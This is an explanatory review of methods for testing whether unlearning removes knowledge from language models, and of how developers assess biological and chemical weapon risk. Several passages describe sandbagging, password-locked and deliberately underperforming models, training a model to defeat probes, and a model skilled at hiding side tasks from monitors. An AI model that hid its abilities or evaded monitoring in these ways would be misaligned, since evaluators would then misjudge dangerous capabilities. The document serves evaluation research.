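| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |

Recognition was between 0.85 and 0.93 in three of the four cases. It was 0.63 in the fourth, but that figure covers only the questions on which the model hid its answer. The same model scored 0.81 on all the questions it knew. The result for the circuit-broken model is consistent with the signs of remaining knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues found after circuit breaking.

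These are averages, and a verdict on a single question is less certain. Dingeto also tried to separate questions whose answers a model was hiding from questions it could not answer, by checking whether the model had recognised a different option from the one it gave. This check had an AUC of 0.72 for the model with the trigger, 0.89 for the password-locked model and 0.85 for the circuit-broken one. For the last two, output probabilities did about as well (0.85 and 0.86), and combining them with the check raised the AUC to 0.93 and 0.90.

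The results after unlearning were very different:

| Model and method | Before | After | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

Dingeto concludes that the test can distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't. The main support for this is the Gemma result, which comes from a single run. The 95 per cent interval is 0.30 to 0.49 for its recognition score and 0.28 to 0.41 for the baseline. These intervals allow a true gap of about 15 points, nearly a third of the original 50. A stricter analysis put recognition at 0.30 and the baseline at 0.34, so there is no sign of a gap that large, but one run can't show how much the result would vary.

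The results are less clear for the other models, which other researchers had unlearned. Recognition in Zephyr fell only partway, and all of these models had also lost knowledge that they were meant to keep. Dingeto's own unlearning was more selective but still affected other subjects. In a run that targeted only cybersecurity material in Gemma, recognition fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

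Dingeto also uses "erasure" in a narrow sense, to mean that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answers back without further training. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, such knowledge is inaccessible to a large set of cues, which is a weaker claim than saying it is unavailable.

### When a probe finds the answer

A probe that scores well may have learned the answers from its own training examples instead of reading them from the model. If most of the training questions about Manchester bands had Oasis as the right answer, a probe could learn to favour activations that represent Oasis. It would then pass a test on the Boardwalk question even if the model had never learned the link between the band and the club.

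The basic precaution is to keep the tested facts, in any wording, out of the probe's training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on separate questions and checked that these did not give away facts in the test. They mostly used questions that the model answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to detect knowledge the model had rather than supply facts it lacked. However, the correct answers they added by hand came from a database, while the model wrote all the other answers, so a difference in form could have helped the probe in some cases.

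Dingeto's probe has stronger safeguards. It reached 0.82 after fitting on ten known questions, far too few to teach it the answers to hundreds of others. A version fitted on WMDP also scored 0.815 on MMLU, close to the score of a version fitted on MMLU itself. On the model with the trigger, a test that used only the text of the options scored 0.30, compared with 0.82 from the activations, so badly written options can't explain the result.

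A probe might also detect the model's output instead of its knowledge. With two options, a model that always lies reveals the right answer by avoiding it, and one probe that could use this scored 98.5 per cent. When Dingeto fitted that probe on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, its accuracy fell to chance, while the comparison between options still worked. Adding **w** to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. The model therefore seems to use this information when it answers, although the change usually did not alter its choice.

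The danger is greater with more powerful probes. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear probe with a decoder that writes out whole answers from one layer's activations. For Llama 2 7B, this decoder has about 131 million adjustable weights, one for each pairing of 4,096 activations with 32,000 tokens. They trained it on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested it on the rest. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, it recovered more of the forgotten material than appeared in the unlearned models' own outputs.

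The decoder was tested on new questions, but it may have been trained on other questions about the same authors. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random split would put about 16 of them, with their answers, in the decoder's training data. The decoder could learn an invented author's nationality or genre from these answers and use it to guess the rest. To tell whether the decoder read an answer from the model or guessed it from its own training data, a tester would need to train the same decoder, with the same answers, on a reference model that was never trained on these authors, and measure its accuracy.

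### When a probe finds nothing

A negative probe result is even harder to interpret. The knowledge may be gone, or it may have taken a form the probe can't detect. The second possibility is serious for RMU, because RMU works by changing activations. Shifting the activations for all four options by the same amount would not affect Dingeto's test, since every score would change equally. But if RMU also rotated or distorted the differences between options, a probe that relies on a single direction could fail while the information remained in another form.

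The results for RMU depend on the probe. Using linear probes, Li and colleagues found little knowledge after RMU, and Dingeto found almost none. But with the decoder, RMU leaked substantially more WMDP biology material than the other unlearning methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested, even though it had the lowest multiple-choice score. They point out that disturbing the ranking of a few letters at one position is enough to defeat a multiple-choice probe. The decoder may have learned some of its answers, so its results do not prove that RMU leaves the knowledge intact, but they do mean that finding little with a linear probe is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

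Reisizadeh and colleagues also show mathematically how a model could hold information without expressing it. A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. If a change in the activations raises the logits for "Oasis", "Blur" and every other token by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Information stored along that direction would not affect any answer, but a probe could still detect it. The argument does not show that unlearning usually has this effect.

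A probe can also fail because it was trained on a different kind of task from the one it is tested on. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for the truth of a model's answers generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. Dingeto's probe transferred well from one exam to another, but all the exams were multiple-choice. When a model was sandbagging on open trivia questions, the probe identified the right answer among candidates sampled from that model 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a test that used only the text.

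If a model has been trained against a probe, the probe's failure to find knowledge is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. PARS, an unlearning method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains a model to make its activations unreadable to their decoder. After unlearning on TOFU, at least one of 64 sampled answers was still right for 73.7 per cent of the questions, down from 84.3 per cent before. Dingeto likewise found that training a model to defeat the recognition test could lower its score to the level for unknown questions while preserving its abilities.

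When a probe finds no trace of the forgotten facts, the best control is to test it on facts the model should have retained. If it reads those as well as it did before unlearning, the probe works, though the forgotten facts may still be present in a form it cannot read. If it fails on both, the result shows only that unlearning disturbed the activations. Even a probe that passes this check describes only the model's current state, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that a little further training can restore behaviour that a model appeared to have lost.

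## Can relearning show whether the knowledge was gone?

A relearning test briefly retrains a model to check whether its parameters still hold knowledge that no longer shows in its answers or activations. Suppose a developer has tried to remove 100 facts about where bands played their first gigs, and a tester retrains the model on 50 of them. Learning where Blur first played doesn't reveal where Oasis did, so if the model's score on the other 50 facts rises from 5 to 60 per cent, the model probably still held most of those answers. Some of the rise may have another cause, such as practice with the questions. To measure this, the tester gives the same retraining to a reference model that was never trained on the facts. If the reference model's score rises from 5 to 10 per cent, about 50 points of the original model's 55-point rise remain as evidence of residual knowledge.

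Testers can also retrain a model on all the removed facts and measure how much faster it learns them than the reference model does. This measure corresponds to Ebbinghaus's savings. It is harder to interpret because something more general than the facts might speed up learning.

### Training on some facts and testing others

The cleanest version of the first design comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead, its parameters after successful unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

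*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) stands for the parameters after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy after retraining as a rough substitute.

They applied RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. The facts to be removed came from dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from the MMLU exam, and WMDP questions without overlapping questions. In each case they retrained the unlearned model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others, chosen so that the training questions would reveal as little as possible about the test questions. Their recovery rate divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

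When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method and all three kinds of fact. Much stronger unlearning often failed to prevent recovery too. The rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 57 per cent after relearning. Correcting both scores for guessing among four options would lower the rate to about 80 per cent, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

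A fourth set of facts gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, gave the model extra training on them and then tried to remove that knowledge. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35 per cent. When they retrained a model that had never been trained on these people, its accuracy on the held-out birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent. If the original model gave nearly all the birth years correctly, that accuracy would equal a recovery rate of 31 or 32 per cent, so the two low rates are close to what retraining would produce if the knowledge were gone.

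The contrast supports the suspicion that facts learned in a short final round of training are easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text also forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than knowledge from later training. A method's success at removing invented facts is therefore weak evidence that it would remove facts learned in pretraining.

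Deeb and Roger warn that failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were removed. Retraining on some facts helps recover others only if the model suppresses them in a similar way, and a model might suppress each fact separately. To make the test harder, they built a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining brought its accuracy on the hidden birthdays back up from 35 to 83 per cent, though this is only one artificial case.

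### Recovery from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether loosely related text could bring back a specific answer. One of TOFU's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, a model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". The researchers retrained it on questions and answers that never mentioned "Le Petit Sultan", and it gave the right title again. Another model recovered the name Hermione Granger after retraining on Harry Potter excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger".

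"Le Petit Sultan" is hard to guess, so its appearance is good evidence that the model had kept the name. Across both experiments, retraining recovered the missing words more than 70 per cent of the time when unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues recovered facts from TOFU while Deeb and Roger recovered few birthdays after gradient difference. The TOFU retraining also included other facts about the same authors, whereas the birthdays were unrelated to one another.

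The retraining text may not need to share a subject with the lost facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark where text closer in subject to the lost facts had seemed to produce more recovery. The sets of text differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training. With equal training, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books. Filler can't teach a model about Harry Potter, but the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which could rise merely because a damaged model had started writing fluent sentences again.

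Their experiment on TOFU avoids that problem by requiring an author's exact full name. The test questions gave a place and date of birth and asked who the author was. Retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors recovered more names than retraining on different questions about the same authors. Yoon and colleagues conclude that sentence form matters more than subject. The reversal curse may also have contributed, because the questions about the same authors mostly gave the name and asked for a detail, while the test gave details and asked for the name. In either case, questions about other people could not have taught the model the missing names.

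General web text can have a similar effect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that training on such text restored biology scores to about their original level after unlearning with RMU and with another method, LLMU.

### Models that had never learned the material

Most of these experiments on pretrained knowledge lack a comparison model that was never trained on it. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues can largely fill that role. They were retrained on scientific text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They remained substantially resistant to relearning throughout, while circuit-broken models recovered much sooner. Some improvement would have been ordinary learning, because the text contained the missing material. The difference in speed is the evidence that circuit breaking had left some of the knowledge in place.

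A second comparison used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target. Training on it left the filtered models' scores unchanged but rapidly undid circuit breaking. Since the filtered models did not learn the answers from WikiText, the circuit-broken models are unlikely to have done so, and their recovery is stronger evidence of residual knowledge than fast relearning from biology text. However, some of the recovery may be a return of general test-taking ability, so only a score above the filtered models' level is evidence of residual knowledge.

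*Beyond Data Filtering* tried to remove biology from small models trained on Wikipedia, then retrained them until they predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The figures it reports can be converted directly into relearning savings.

| Model | Training steps needed | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology articles only | 325 | 85 million |
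| Filtered, biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

Compared with the stricter filter, the RMU model needed 86 per cent fewer steps (50 instead of 350). The models had only 254 million parameters, so the figure may not hold for larger ones.

The RMU model might have relearned faster because its answers were better to begin with. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility almost entirely in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only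 model. They found the same pattern when the removed skill was multiplication and division.

So matching the reference's answers is not enough to show that knowledge is gone. But what remained may have been a general grasp of Korean rather than any particular fact. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found a similar advantage in speech models that had switched completely from one language to another and then relearned the first.

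*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) uses a control to separate the effect of learning a specific fact from that of general practice. Some models first learned the right answer to a question, and others learned a plausible wrong one. If practice with the question were enough to speed up relearning, the wrong answer should have helped too. It slightly slowed relearning in all three runs, although in two of them the uncertainty was large enough that it could have saved training steps. The wrong answers serve the same purpose as the shuffled number–noun pairs in Nelson's experiments on people.

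### Can the test add what it finds?

Retraining changes a model, so a tester may create some of the knowledge that the test then detects. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen them. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for returning memory.

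This is a serious objection to tests without a never-trained reference. Tests with one can answer it by giving the reference the same retraining and subtracting its improvement. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays but not for the pretrained facts, so their 88 per cent figure for those facts depends on the assumption that the retraining questions revealed little of the tested knowledge. The filtered models make that assumption more plausible for the biology material, at least when the retraining text is unrelated.

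The amount of retraining also limits how much knowledge it could have added. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Retraining on five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4 per cent, a gain of roughly 400 correct answers, far more than five examples could contain. The examples might teach the model to exploit clues again, but always choosing the longest option scores only 46 per cent, too little to explain the whole recovery.

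Removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Xiang and colleagues shifted unlearned models' activations in a single direction while the models answered questions, and restored about 50 per cent of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. One shift applied to every question is unlikely to supply many separate facts. However, the shift was not wholly independent of the lost knowledge, because they calculated its direction by comparing each unlearned model with its earlier version, which could still answer the questions.

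Feng and colleagues raise a second problem, which a reference model does not fully solve. After retraining, unlearned models regained their original WMDP scores when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but recovered less when scored on the text of each answer, especially after unlearning with NPO. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so their results show that the models could choose the right answers again, but not whether they could produce them. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test could add, and report results from several test formats.

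### When probes and relearning disagree

*Compared to What?* (2026) ran linear probes and relearning tests on the same models. It scaled the results so that 0 matches a model that never learned the facts and 1 matches a model that holds them. The probe results below come from one layer.

| Model | Linear probe | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Facts deliberately suppressed | 0.78 to 1.00 | – |
| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
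| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

The probe detected almost nothing after NPO and RMU. A bad probe alone doesn't explain this, since it worked on models known to be suppressing the facts. Yet when the NPO and RMU models relearned half of the removed material, their accuracy on the other half rose much more than in models that had never learned any of it. The NPO result holds on average but is unreliable for single facts, since its AUC against the never-taught models was only 0.58 to 0.61. For RMU, the AUC was 0.82.

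Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things. A linear probe depends on the current activations, while retraining can make associations that remain in the parameters usable again. Dingeto's near-baseline result for RMU therefore shows only that this probe could not read the answers. Probes can still work after other unlearning methods. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that, in a model other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, probes read the answers to easy questions about as well as in the original model.

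RMU's score of 3.2 can't mean that the model held three times as much knowledge as one that had never unlearned anything. A model that already gives many right answers has less room to improve, which may explain part of the score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a related point about comparing methods by how far accuracy rises. A model that goes from 25 to 60 per cent gains more than one that goes from 40 to 60, but both end with the same accuracy. A large gain over the never-taught models is evidence that some knowledge remained, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much.

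Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than fast relearning is that it remains, partly because developers can train a model to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures success by how long a model takes to relearn, and presents a method meant to lengthen that time. The delay could come from removing the knowledge or from making the parameters harder to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested one model that its developers had designed to resist retraining. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy from it as from the original model.

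A model can also lose the knowledge itself, but this may take far longer than getting it to stop giving the answers. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial grammar and then on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in context. Their internal representations of those rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. A developer who ends unlearning as soon as the answers disappear may therefore leave the knowledge in place.

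## What does the choice of probe mean for dangerous-capability tests?

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish many of the results in a document called a system card, and use them to decide which safeguards the model needs and who may use it without those safeguards. Missing the Oasis fact harms nobody, but a developer whose test misses dangerous knowledge might let anyone download the model's parameters, and nobody can take back the copies afterwards.

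### Why absence takes more evidence than presence

Suppose an unlearned model picks the right band in 70 of 100 four-option questions about first gigs, and a reference model never trained on these facts does so in 30. The unlearned model still holds many of the facts, even if it fails every open and cloze question about them and a linear probe finds nothing. The tester only has to rule out other explanations for the score, such as the model picking the longest option each time.

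If the unlearned model also scores 30, the tester can conclude much less. The facts may be gone, or unlearning may have disrupted how the model handles lettered options. The questions may also be poor cues for facts it still has, or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Two properties of a test produce this asymmetry. Let *s* be the probability that it detects knowledge that remains, and *f* the probability that it reports knowledge that is not there. If a tester starts out thinking that the knowledge is as likely to remain as not, and the test finds nothing, the probability that the knowledge remains is

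(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*))

With *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01, a positive result raises the probability that the knowledge remains from 50 to 98 per cent, while a negative one lowers it only to 29 per cent. If the test detects remaining knowledge just one time in ten, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50 to 48 per cent.

A tester can estimate *f* by running the test on a never-trained reference. To estimate *s*, the tester has to run it on knowledge the model has, such as facts from the retain set. This may overstate how well the test detects suppressed knowledge, since facts that nobody tried to remove are probably easier to detect. A stricter check uses a model that knows the facts but hides them, as Dingeto did with models trained to give wrong answers.

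Adding tests helps if they can miss knowledge for different reasons. If three independent tests with the values above all find nothing, the probability that the knowledge remains falls to 6 per cent. But RMU changes a model's activations, which can make a multiple-choice test and a linear probe both miss the knowledge. If the same change would make all three tests miss it, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 29 per cent. To claim that knowledge is absent, evaluators therefore need negative results from tests as different as open questions, forced choices and brief retraining, and each test must have successfully detected knowledge the model has.

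### Knowing an answer and being able to help

Someone who can pick the right explanation for a collapsed loaf of bread from a list of four may still be a poor baker. In a kitchen, they would have to think of the possible causes themselves, work out from the loaf which one applied, and change the recipe without spoiling something else.

WMDP-Bio has the same limitation. O'Brien and colleagues say that it measures factual knowledge of subjects related to biological risk but does not directly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm, which may also require interpreting images and using software tools. A high score is therefore little evidence of danger by itself, but it is a reason to test further.

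A low score can also mislead, because a model doesn't need to recall information that a user pastes into the prompt or that it can find by searching the web.

### The open-book experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much their filtered models could do with such a document. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the collection that WMDP's developers had assembled for unlearning, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to have a single answer that an expert would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question and options, and "open-book", with the passage that contained the answer.

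The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the passage was in the prompt. The questions were trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the experiment shows little more than reading comprehension. No question tested whether a model could compare several papers, notice that one of them is wrong or adapt a method to different equipment, which a user with a real project might need.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may give little extra help, because its user could search directly. This is convincing for facts that anyone can look up in a minute, but less so when the user doesn't know what to search for or can't understand the paper they find. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible benefit for developers who keep their models' parameters private. They could train a model without the sensitive facts and let only trusted users connect it to a database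 that contains them.

By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models tended not to answer correctly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Missing information can't explain that failure. An open-book test can therefore help separate two kinds of low closed-book score. A cooperative model that merely lacks the facts should improve when given the passage, while a model that cannot process the subject, or avoids it, may not. However, no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with the open-book passage.

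### When a model may be holding back

A model may also give a wrong answer on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A grader who sees only the answers cannot tell a deliberate wrong answer from an honest wrong guess, and repeating the question won't help if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

Refusals also lower scores, but a tester can see them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered scores in several biology tests. Anthropic therefore took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

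Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that leading models of the time could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge when told to, while keeping their scores on general tests. They also trained models to hide an ability from anyone who lacked a password, and found that models could aim for a particular score. A normal score on a general test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is showing its full ability on a dangerous-capability test. People caused the underperformance in all of these experiments, so the results don't show that a model would underperform by itself.

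Evaluators try to overcome this through elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models with hidden abilities and tried several ways of revealing them. Some methods that worked on multiple-choice questions failed when the hidden ability was writing code. An evaluator who checked a method only on multiple-choice questions could therefore trust it too much on an open-ended task. The password-locked and circuit-broken models in Dingeto's recognition test came from this work.

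### Tests for feigned memory loss

Psychologists sometimes have to judge whether a person who reports amnesia is pretending, perhaps to win compensation or avoid a trial. One method is to make the person choose between two answers to questions about something they say they have forgotten. For example, a man might claim to remember nothing of a concert he attended. The psychologist would ask him 25 questions, such as whether the singer wore a red or a blue jacket, and make him choose even when he says he has no idea.

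If he remembers nothing, he should get about half of the questions right. He would have only a 2.2 per cent chance of getting seven or fewer right by guessing. A score that low would suggest that he recognises the right answers and avoids them, so his wrong answers would be evidence of memory. The test works only if both answers seem equally likely to someone who wasn't at the concert. The psychologist can check this by asking the same questions of people who missed it, who serve the same purpose as a reference model that was never trained on the material.

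Someone who scores near 50 per cent on a two-choice memory test may still be faking, since he could have answered at random on purpose. Tombaugh's Test of Memory Malingering, published in 1996, instead uses a task that is easier than it looks. People see 50 line drawings, then pick each one out from a pair that includes a new drawing. Fewer than 45 correct on the second round suggests poor effort, because most people with genuine memory problems do better than that. Random guessing would give 25 on average, and 17 or fewer would occur by luck only 1.6 per cent of the time. The cut-off of 45 catches many pretenders who would never score below chance, but it can also wrongly flag people with severe dementia.

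Both ideas carry over to language models with some changes. A score far below chance is weaker evidence of memory in an unlearned model, because the model may have learned to avoid correct answers during unlearning. A score at chance is poor evidence of ignorance if a model can aim for a particular score. An open-book question is roughly equivalent to the easy test, because a cooperative model should pass it whether or not it knows the subject. A model that fails may be holding back or may have been damaged. Passing doesn't rule out that the model is hiding what it knows on closed-book questions.

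Developers also look for sandbagging outside test answers. Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found no instances. It also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The monitoring result is therefore another negative result whose value depends on how much sandbagging the monitors would have caught. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, alongside fixed question sets and testing by outsiders.

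### Which biology tests developers use

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The company tested Mythos 5.1 in several formats.

| Test | Format | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
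|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple choice, with images | 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for experts |
| Two long virology tasks | Task-based, with the model working as an agent | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| DNA design | Task-based, with automatic scoring | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 targets |
| Expert red teaming | Open-ended, rated by specialists | Biologists' median rating for usefulness was 2 out of 4 |
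| Planning exercise | Task-based, for teams of people using the model | Non-specialists did almost as well as specialists |

Anthropic also set the model two tasks that involved predicting or designing biological sequences, one of which 57 people had attempted.

The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is harder than an ordinary multiple-choice exam. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question presents an experiment, often with a picture, and respondents must say what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web. An expert average of 22 per cent is not below chance, because respondents must mark every correct statement in a list, which is much harder to do by guessing than picking one option in four.

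Small changes to a test can alter how models rank. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT so that it could use newer models' settings for thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic considers these differences too small to be meaningful. That seems right, and it implies that a gap of a few points between two models on the VCT is not meaningful either.

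Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, but specialists who worked with it on open-ended problems were less impressed. On their rating scale, a 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 0 meant that its information was no better than textbooks or a simple web search. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Reviewers praised its literature reviews but found that it got orders of magnitude wrong and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Evidently, the model could recognise the best next step in a written scenario and still make such mistakes when it had to produce a plan.

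How much a model helps also depends on its user. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model's suggestions caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some of the company's science fellows also took part in the red teaming and reported that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the model's knowledge was available but accessible only to a user with the right cues. A test with expert-written questions may therefore overestimate what a novice could get from the same model.

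### Do task-based tests settle the matter?

Tasks are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but their scores can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA design test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work. The automatic scoring can reject a valid approach and pass one that would fail in a laboratory.

In the planning exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the five teams included a plant-disease specialist. Those two scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a plant-disease specialist beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, conclude that the model largely made up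 for the missing expertise.

The scores may also be similar because the graders could not detect expertise in a plan of this kind. To rule this out, they would have to grade plans that specialists and non-specialists wrote without the model. Every team used the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it helped them. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but that is their own estimate. With only five teams, one unusually good biologist could also change the result.

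Newer models have brought modest gains on this kind of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model and that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so the company can offer it to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the system card for an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged the model good at reviewing literature but poor at recognizing which technical details matter.

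### What developers conclude

Anthropic says that nobody can be fully confident whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and limits who may bypass them. In *ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI similarly classed the system of that name as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help someone cause serious harm. When tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can act as if the model has it, though this also blocks some harmless research.

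Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misjudged its own accuracy and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion about that model, because several of these weaknesses had not improved. The evidence that the models lack CB-2 capabilities thus consists mainly of failures that people observed while working with them.

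*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, argues that the expert panels were too small for this purpose. They may have included fewer than ten people, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The critique also suggests that poor elicitation lowered the score on one of the automated tests, and it faults Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check its conclusion about CB-2. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist, but nobody has measured *s* for these panels, so it is unclear how often the same experts would give that rating to advice from a real one.

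The weaknesses are still better evidence than low scores alone. Several reviewers saw the model make specific errors when they wanted it to succeed, and a badly worded question or faulty grader is less likely to explain those errors than a low score. The model could still have been sandbagging, and another user might find a way around the errors. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal in advance the first model that does.
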